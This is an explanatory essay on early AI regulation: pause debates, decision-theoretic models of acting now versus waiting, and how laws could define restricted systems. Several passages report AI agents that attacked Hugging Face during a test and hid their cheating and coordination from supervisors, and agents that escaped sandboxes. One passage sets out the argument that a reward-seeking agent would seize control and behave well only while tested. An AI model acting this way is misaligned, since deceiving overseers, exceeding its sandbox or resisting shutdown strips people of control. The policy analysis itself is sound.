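Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who supports some international regulation, thinks a pause would do harm. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she argues that a worldwide pause is unlikely, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to an unacceptable level. A partial pause avoids that danger but leaves out the countries and companies that refuse to join.

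In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she also predicted a "winter" for safety research, in which researchers would have no new models to test their theories on, so plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy. She thinks this happened before, when people theorised about dangerous AI without capable systems to study.

That objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because researchers could learn much more during a halt from today's models than from those available then. They would presumably run out of new findings eventually, so her argument still counts against a very long pause.

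A pause might also end badly. If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods while they are barred from training larger models, they could make a sudden jump when the pause ends, with less time to learn from the models in between. *We're Not Ready*, another forum post on pausing, considers a moratorium that doesn't slow chip production or improvements in method. Its author would still be hopeful because the moratorium would show other countries how seriously the US took the threat, but the author has "very low confidence" in this judgement. The post contrasts this with a poorly enforced pause by executive order, which the next president would probably overturn.

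Some restrictions on technology have been brief, and others have lasted decades. Biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines the following year. But the US banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than half a century. An expiry date that only a new vote can extend would make a brief restriction more likely.

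### The race with China

The Trump administration mainly argues that the US has to win the AI race. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, described the US as being "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In September 2026, as company heads asked for a slowdown, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

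People who take the dangers very seriously can hold a similar view. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's whole framework, yet argues that the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. If AI is as powerful as people alarmed by it believe, it would be terrible for an authoritarian government to have the best AI.

The argument is strong against a long pause by the US alone. AISI estimates that downloadable models, many of the best of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. A year-long halt could plausibly erase that lead, but a few weeks of testing would not. China also has its own rules. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, though that assessment largely concerns what they say.

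Winning also helps only if the winner can control what it has built. A superintelligence that escaped from an American company would be no safer for Americans than one that escaped from a Chinese company. Rivals might also sabotage the data centres of a country that seemed close to dominance, using cyberattacks or even missiles. An agreement that bound both the United States and China would avoid most of these problems, provided each could check that the other was complying.

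### Rules that opponents accept

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each objection counts against three kinds of early rule.

| Objection | Reporting, audits and whistleblower protection | Tests or licences before release | A ban on creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators know too little | Weak, since reports reduce the ignorance | Strong if the requirements are detailed | Strong, since a ban relies most on forecasts |
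| Power becomes concentrated | Weak | Strong for licences | Strong if enforcement needs a very powerful authority |
| Large companies benefit | Moderate, without exemptions | Strong, without exemptions | Weak if it applies to everyone |
| Innovation, cures and growth suffer | Weak | Depends on the delay | Strong |
| Safety research stalls | Weak | Weak | Strong if it lasts for years |
| China takes the lead | Weak | Weak if tests take weeks | Strong if one country acts alone |

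No objection is strong against all three. Narayanan and Kapoor list several policies that they think would help however AI develops, including transparency requirements, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these would be binding rules made early. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, adds that their case doesn't extend to laws on the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes.

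They oppose "extraordinary" intervention, which their May 2026 essay identifies by three signs: it restricts people because of harms that haven't yet occurred, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. A ban on superintelligence that Congress had debated and passed would clearly show only the first sign. The second applies to a company whose customer misuses its model, but hardly to one whose own AI agents attack somebody during a test.

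Narayanan went further in September, arguing that the point at which AI could improve itself in a closed loop, without enough human involvement for oversight, is a more important and more practical target for regulation than training compute or superintelligence. A rule against closing that loop would restrict how companies create AI before anyone had built the AI it is meant to prevent.

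## Can the choice between acting early and waiting be calculated?

No calculation can settle whether to regulate AI early, because nobody knows some of the numbers it needs. But trying the calculation forces people to state their assumptions, and two people who disagree about regulation often disagree about only one or two numbers.

### A model with five numbers

Suppose a legislature can pass a rule now or wait for proof that a technology is dangerous. Let

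- *p* be the chance that the technology is dangerous
- *L* be the loss if it is dangerous and there is no rule
- *r* be the share of that loss an early rule would prevent
- *w* be the share of that protection still available after waiting for proof
- *C* be the cost of having the rule in the meantime

A legislature that acts early can expect to lose *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *C*. One that waits can expect to lose *p* × (1 − *r* × *w*) × *L*. If proof arrives, both end up with the rule, so its later costs cancel out. Acting early is therefore better if

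*p* × *r* × *L* × (1 − *w*) > *C*.

With *p* = 5%, *r* = 0.4, *w* = 0.5, *L* = 1,000 and *C* = 10, the left side is 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 10, which equals *C*, so the two choices are equally good. The table changes one number at a time. Acting early is better wherever the benefit is above 10.

| Number changed | Benefit at a low value | Benefit at a high value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 (if *p* = 0.5%) | 40 (if *p* = 20%) |
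| *w* | 19 (if *w* = 0.05) | 1 (if *w* = 0.95) |
| *r* | 5 (if *r* = 0.2) | 15 (if *r* = 0.6) |
| *L* | 5 (if *L* = 500) | 20 (if *L* = 2,000) |

People disagree most about *p* and *w*. The two estimates of extinction risk that Mandel cites, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of about eight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to respond, which makes *w* high. Bengio and colleagues fear irreversible harm, which makes it low. A sceptic who chooses *p* = 0.5% and *w* = 0.95 gets a benefit of 0.1. A worried person who chooses 20% and 0.05 gets 76, which is 760 times as much, even though they agree on all the other values.

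*L* could also be far larger than 1,000, since it might include everyone's life. If *L* is 100,000, acting early is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.05%. But sceptics argue that extinction won't happen, or that there will be time to prevent it. They rarely argue that it would be a small loss.

*C* depends mostly on which rule the legislature is considering. With the other numbers unchanged, a reporting duty that costs 1 is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.5%, but for a rule that costs 100, *p* must be above 50%. This helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor can support mandatory reporting and still oppose drastic restrictions.

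In the model, *w* can be greater than 1, because a legislature that waits may learn enough to write a rule that prevents more harm than the early one would have. The left side is then negative, and waiting is better even if the early rule costs nothing. Amodei's complaint that a law from 2023 could have missed the main dangers is roughly this argument. It is much weaker if the legislature can pass a rule now and improve it later.

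### Adopting a technology while learning about it

In the inequality, proof arrives all at once, but people usually learn about a danger gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) calculates how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology while people are still learning how dangerous it is.

In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, such as a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. The more productive the new technology has become, the more damage the disaster does, and some sectors can't switch back to the old technology afterwards.

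Each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring. If *m* is the initial chance that the technology is disastrous, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, the chance after *t* quiet years is

*m*e^(−*λt*) / (*m*e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *m*).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a new technology will cause a disaster (*m* = 20%). They set the yearly rate at *λ* = 0.05, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average. The chance that one is coming falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3% after 40. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output from switching now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it if it proves disastrous.

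If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower in the second case because a faster-improving technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

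The 40 and 60 years depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies are equally productive at the start, so switching brings no gain at first. Under their formula, no sector would switch for about the first 18 years in the 2.6% case. They also assume that people learn equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people learn about AI mainly by using it, they will learn less when adoption is slow.

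The model also covers only the use of a technology, not its creation, so it doesn't apply to an accident during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face. It does support some rules on use, because companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, and the most harmful uses may be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. They show that a government can improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting the others use it.

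### Growth against extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output, which is a poor measure of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) deals with extinction directly. He asks how long people should keep using AI if it raises economic growth to 10% a year but each year of use carries a small chance of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the US at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly 6. People should keep using the AI as long as this ratio is below *g*/*δ*, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, so they should continue until the ratio reaches 10.

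The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. The curvature of utility measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With low curvature (logarithmic utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a curvature of 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and people should stop at once with either curvature.

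Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people face the whole risk of extinction when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much better money can make a person's life. Longer life justifies a much larger risk because it is the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. So two people who agree about *p* can still disagree about AI if one cares more about wealth or expects more cures.

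Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up". He also leaves out safety research, so people in the model can't make AI safer by waiting. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about longer life much further. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence now rather than never increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

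That figure has little bearing on early regulation, because few people are choosing between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's comparison of launching now with launching later is more useful. If people have 40 years left on average, roughly 2.5% die each year. Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk, and a year of safety work would cut that to 15%. The chance of surviving to benefit rises from 80% to about 83% (0.975 × 85%), so waiting a year is worthwhile. If the work cuts the risk only to 19%, the chance falls to 79%, so launching now is better.

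In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. He thinks it would often be best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But he counts only people alive today. If future generations also count, extinction would be a greater loss, and there is more reason to wait.

### The value of keeping options open

Waiting can be valuable even when acting now looks worthwhile, because it lets people use what they learn in the meantime. Economists call this option value.

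Suppose an AI system has a 95% chance of being safe, which would bring a benefit of 100, and a 5% chance of being dangerous, which would cause a loss of 1,000. Building it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so it seems worthwhile. But if a year of study would reveal whether the system is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, a developer who waits and builds only a safe system can expect 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, nearly twice as much.

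The result depends on the harm being irreversible and on the developer learning something from the year of study. If the developer could switch off a dangerous system after losing only 20, building now would be worth 94 and waiting would be a mistake. If the study revealed nothing and the developer built the system anyway, the delay would only reduce the value to 35.5.

The same reasoning applies to laws. In the five-number model, the legislature drops the rule if the technology turns out to be harmless. Suppose it can't, and a useless rule goes on costing 190 after the initial 10. With the other numbers unchanged, acting early is better only if

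200*p* > 10 + 190 × (1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above about 51%, compared with 5% before.

Option value therefore supports waiting to regulate when a rule would be hard to repeal, and waiting to build AGI when the harm would be hard to reverse. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to increase their regulatory capacity now so that they can still choose between acting and waiting.

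A bad law is easier to undo than a dangerous machine, though. Congress could have repealed even the long ban on supersonic flights at any time. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible, because people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how to.

### Speed limits and trial releases

A legislature has options between a ban and doing nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence of safety comes in. They distinguish learning by doing, or scaling up and seeing what happens, from learning by waiting, which is safer but delays the benefits.

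The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result, no matter how the company learns or how much more it stands to gain than society does. The limit leaves the company free to go slower, which it may do because of bad news that the regulator hasn't seen. They also prove that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the policy later.

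The guarantee holds even when the regulator lacks information about the company, but the regulator still needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous. It must also be able to measure how far the company has scaled up and stop it from going further.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator either allow a system's immediate release or require a sandbox trial and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax on harm doesn't work as well because the regulator can't observe developers' differing beliefs about the risk. Their policy suits a product that a regulator can keep inside the sandbox, but AI agents have already escaped from several sandboxes.

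### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

One objection to these models is that their inputs are guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman took an estimate of extinction risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters, which gave them their 20%. A precise answer based on an invented number can mislead people more than admitting that we don't know.

The calculations can also contain unnoticed errors. Houlden's online post *‘The AI Dilemma’* extended Jones's model to include pauses for safety work. In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code contained a mistake. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases.

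One response is to try a wide range of numbers, as Jones (2025) does for safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. In his simplest version, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of the spending, times the risk, times the value of a life measured in years of consumption. With cautious values, this is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. He then ran the full model many times with values drawn at random from broad ranges. In most cases it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even without counting the benefit to future generations. Spending nothing was right mainly when the risk was low and the spending ineffective. The ranges are still his own judgement, but a critic has to reject most of a range rather than a single number.

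Some conclusions hardly depend on the probability of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from a lab's customers or from its work on more capable models. In Gan's main scenario, taking it from customers and doing more of the safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The same condition determines which source is cheaper in both cases. Gan describes the figures as risk judgements, not estimates.

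A legislature could also ignore probabilities and choose the option it would regret least in the worst case, a method called minimax regret. Gan uses it to choose a rule before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the five-number model, a legislature that waits and is wrong loses 200 of protection but saves 10, so its regret is 190. One that acts early and is wrong regrets only the 10 it spent, so a legislature using this method would act early. But it would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, and the same reasoning would justify rules against almost anything.

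It is usually more sensible to ask how large *p* must be for a particular rule to be worthwhile. A legislator who can't tell whether *p* is 1% or 10% can still support the reporting duty that costs 1, because its benefit is 2 in one case and 20 in the other. The rule that costs 100 isn't worthwhile in either case if *L* is 1,000, but is worthwhile in both if *L* is 100,000. So to judge a costly rule such as a ban, the legislator must also decide how much worse extinction would be than the losses governments usually deal with.

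## How could a law define the machines it restricts?

Legislators who support a rule despite its drawbacks still have to define which machines it covers. Developers need to know in advance whether a project is legal, and prosecutors need to be able to prove a violation. The word "superintelligence" doesn't help much with either, because people define it differently and have no agreed test for it.

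Drafters need a trigger, a fact about a system or its development that brings the rule into effect. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, how its developers designed it, how far it outperforms people, and how quickly AI is improving itself. Drafters also have to choose what the trigger sets off, from an audit to a prison sentence.

### Computing power

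Training compute is the easiest trigger to calculate. For a language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per weight for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the weight. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those are included in the formula.

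Training a model with 100 billion weights on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* instead proposes a ban on using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a system or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one, until countries agree to raise the limits.

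Developers choose a model's size and the amount of data before they start training it, so a regulator can apply a trigger based on those two quantities before a dangerous machine exists. A regulator cannot apply any of the tests of ability that early.

A fixed compute threshold covers less over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later with 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many and well under a 10²⁵ threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and its range of 5 to 14 months implies a reduction over two years of anywhere from about 3-fold to 28-fold. A regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but a lower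 threshold also covers more models from small companies and universities as chips get cheaper.

The formula also leaves out computing done after training. With the same training compute, a model that reasons for an hour can solve problems that it would fail in a second. Limits on running a model address this only partly. Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as communicated with each other in OpenAI's July tests, each use 100 billion weights and write 100 tokens a second. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so together they perform 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 4,000 times less than Aguirre's limit. The size and speed are invented, but even much larger agents would stay well below the limit.

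### What the machine can do

A law could instead describe the abilities it forbids, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar try to do. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary of the bill, give two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one:

- Its mental abilities "match or exceed" those of humans in "a broad range" of areas, or someone could easily modify it so that they did.
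- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Journalists described a narrower bill. An Associated Press story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, refers to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". In the version that accompanied Data for Progress's September poll, a system had to both surpass human cognition and be able to resist being shut down, conditions that the sponsors' summary doesn't combine.

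The difference between matching people and exceeding them could decide whether products already on sale are legal. GPT-5 got full marks in some areas of the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and newer models are much more capable. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that these newer models match people across "a broad range" of tasks, since the phrase doesn't require all tasks. The defence could point to what GPT-5 lacked, such as lasting memory. Casar presumably doesn't want to outlaw existing chatbots, because he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

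A definition that uses "exceeds" is less likely to cover existing products, but only if the law also specifies which humans a machine must exceed. With its more helpful harness, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the median player on nearly every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra may exceed the ability of an average adult in quite a few areas, but nobody has shown that any current model exceeds the best person in each field. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI avoid this ambiguity by giving a percentile of skilled adults, and a statute could do the same.

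The wording about easy modification is also hard to apply. Astra did far better on those games when ARC Prize changed the software around it. A developer who tested only the weaker set-up could honestly conclude that a model was legal, even if a customer could make it illegal in an afternoon by changing that software.

Nobody can safely test whether a machine could disempower humanity, so a regulator would have to test for the smaller abilities it would need to do so. The bill seems to take this approach. Roll Call reports that it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives a different list. There, the definition of superintelligence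 includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down, though these look more like precursors than superintelligence itself.

If any one of those characteristics is enough, the ban may already cover existing models, whichever verb it uses. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and coordination from the people supervising them. A prosecutor could cite this as a clear example of deceiving humans.

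Besides its prohibition, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means a court dissolves the company.

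A rule triggered by a model's capabilities takes effect late, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A company could break the law on developing superintelligence without meaning to, and find out from its own test results. That risk would give companies a strong reason not to run the tests. Requiring developers to submit plans before training helps with the most ambitious projects, but developers can't list abilities they don't expect.

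Reports also disagree about when the sponsors introduced the bill. MeriTalk gives 3 September, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, issued that day by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, calls the legislation "forthcoming". The sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, when it still had no number.

### How developers build it

Some researchers would restrict a type of machine instead of a level of ability. In "Regulating advanced artificial agents" (*Science*, April 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed that governments prohibit sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Such an agent is designed to make plans and to prefer those that it expects to serve its goal better over a long period.

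The argument begins with reinforcement learning, in which developers train an agent to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a computer sends to the agent. A capable enough agent might realise that the surest way to get a high number for years is to take control of that computer and keep people away from it. Testing the agent first doesn't solve the problem. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until it ends, while one that doesn't may try to take control during the test and could succeed.

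Under this proposal, regulators would estimate the resources needed to build a dangerous planning agent and control the development of systems above that level. Developers could not earn a licence by passing safety tests. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays could be extremely good at its job and remain legal, because it doesn't plan anything.

Aguirre's proposal also depends on design, but in a different way. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one machine. AlphaFold is intelligent but has no autonomy and knows nothing except proteins. A self-driving car is autonomous but can't do anything else. His rules get stricter as a system combines more of the three:

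- A system that is strong in one faces no special conditions on training.
- A system that is strong in two needs registration before training, and a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its purpose.
- A system that is strong in all three needs official approval before training and a much more demanding safety case.

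His compute limits apply on top of these rules.

The main difficulty with a design trigger is that other software can turn a chatbot into an agent. A company could sell a model that only answers questions, and a customer could connect it to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step of a plan. The company would have obeyed a rule about agents, but the agent would exist anyway. The rule could cover customers too, but it would then apply to thousands of businesses instead of a dozen developers.

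It is also unclear how long "long-term" is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so in order to pass a test, and they finished quickly. A rule on systems that plan years ahead would not have covered them, and a rule broad enough to include systems that plan over hours would also cover a large share of the software that companies now sell for programming. Cohen and colleagues were thinking of an agent that protects its reward far into the future, so their definition suits the permanent loss of control they fear better than the accidents of 2026.

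### How far it is ahead of people

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They propose an industry standard, but a legislature could write the same limits into law.

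OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests, to measure the gap. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) gives the example of a model that has narrowed the next token to ten equally likely candidates, whose perplexity is therefore 10. The best possible score is 1, for a model that always predicts the right token with certainty.

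For a longer text, the calculation averages over all the tokens. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Suppose a text has only two tokens left, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50% and 12.5%. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 ≈ 1.39, and the perplexity is *e*^1.39 ≈ 4. On average, the model was as unsure as somebody choosing among four equally likely tokens.

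The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published the company's own scores eight days earlier. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexities. The table's other columns convert them on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers normally do.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
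| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences in score look tiny next to the differences in what the models can do. Pachocki argues that this one number has fallen with every generation and that new abilities appear as it falls, though he admits nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He doesn't know what will appear around 0.70 either. He wants developers to agree on how to test such models before using them, and to commit to a limit they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

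Perplexity has an advantage over training compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with an eighth of the compute, the model's perplexity is the same, so a rule based on perplexity still applies.

But skill at predicting the next token is a poor measure of the gap between machines and people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models at this task, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, machines overtook people years before concern about controlling them became widespread. The score can rank models against each other, but someone would still have to decide on other grounds which score is too far ahead of people.

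OpenAI also measured these scores on its own internal code. Pachocki chose that code because his company relies on it most, and he concedes that the test would be unfair to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had seen little code. A model that was very good at law or persuasion could still get an unimpressive score.

Perplexity also reflects only the first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the period in which reasoning models arrived. If governments had set a limit just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023, AI could have improved enormously without any company reaching that limit.

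Scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a word the same probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 4. If one company splits the word into two tokens and the other into four, the first reports an average of 2 per token and the second an average of 1, so the second model looks far better. Microsoft's score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model can fairly be compared with OpenAI's, but only because the model uses the same tokens as OpenAI's and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, which would remove this problem but not the need for a shared test. Google DeepMind researchers warn that a good score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI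 Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Some of any text is impossible to predict, so the score can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects that as the score nears its minimum, smaller improvements in it will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence. This would make a legal limit based on the score harder to apply, because the most important improvements would be the hardest to measure.

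Companies normally want their models to score well, but a company near a legal limit would want a worse score. It could get one by training on less text of the kind used in the test. A regulator would need to choose the test text, keep it secret and change it regularly.

The first safeguard OpenAI would require is monitorability, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing. At present, that depends largely on reading the model's written reasoning. The requirement calls for proof of safety, but its strictness depends on a threshold that no one has set yet. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be. In a post quoted in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called his proposal "a high-level idea" and wrote that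 "the details will matter a lot".

### How fast AI improves itself

On the same day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed five principles for legislation. The most unusual is a rule about speed, which would limit recursive self-improvement. He argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, though people treat it as something that either happens or doesn't. At one extreme, AI models have for years helped Anthropic with routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which worries almost nobody. At the other, a model could build its successor, which builds another, with no human involved or able to follow. A law has to draw a line somewhere between these.

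Amodei would set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A company that finished a model on 1 January, for example, could use it to write poems or search for new drugs immediately, but could not use it to work on its successor until March or April.

This rule requires a delay, and nobody has to define AGI to apply it. The drawback is that research continues with the previous model during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much time the delay would gain, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

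| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting 14 days, as Anthropic now does | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. He supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, because he thinks many years of slower progress are necessary.

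Olle Häggström criticizes the 14 days much more harshly. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Claude will go through six more generations once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, if no company found a way around the rule.

The wait applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making ten small upgrades, each too minor to count. The regulator would need a measure of capability to add them up. Perplexity or a set of tests might serve, though with the same problems they have elsewhere. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as using a model to improve the next one. An engineer could probably ask the new model to fix a spreadsheet used for planning a training run,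 but it is hard to say exactly where permitted use ends.

Amodei's other principles don't depend on the wait. He would require companies to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The remaining principle, as the Associated Press reported it, would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

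That last measure combines a capability trigger with proof of safety. Lifland thinks it is the wrong approach because the science of assessing risk is too immature to avoid disputed judgements. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which an inspector can count. Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar worry about risk assessments in his reply to Amodei, where he doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

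Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, is planning a Human Control Over AI Act that would go much further than a delay. It would prohibit models *capable* of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards was in place. Crowell & Moring reports that it would also create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, and that it would treat deploying AI that destroys civilian populations as a crime against humanity.

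The word "capable" is ambiguous here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes current agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, and treats agents that could build and train models as a possible later stage. A court might say that today's agents are already capable of part of the process, or that they are capable of none of it until they can do all of it. Khanna's rule would restrict what a model could do if somebody let it, whereas Amodei's restricts what a company does with a model, which leaves a record.

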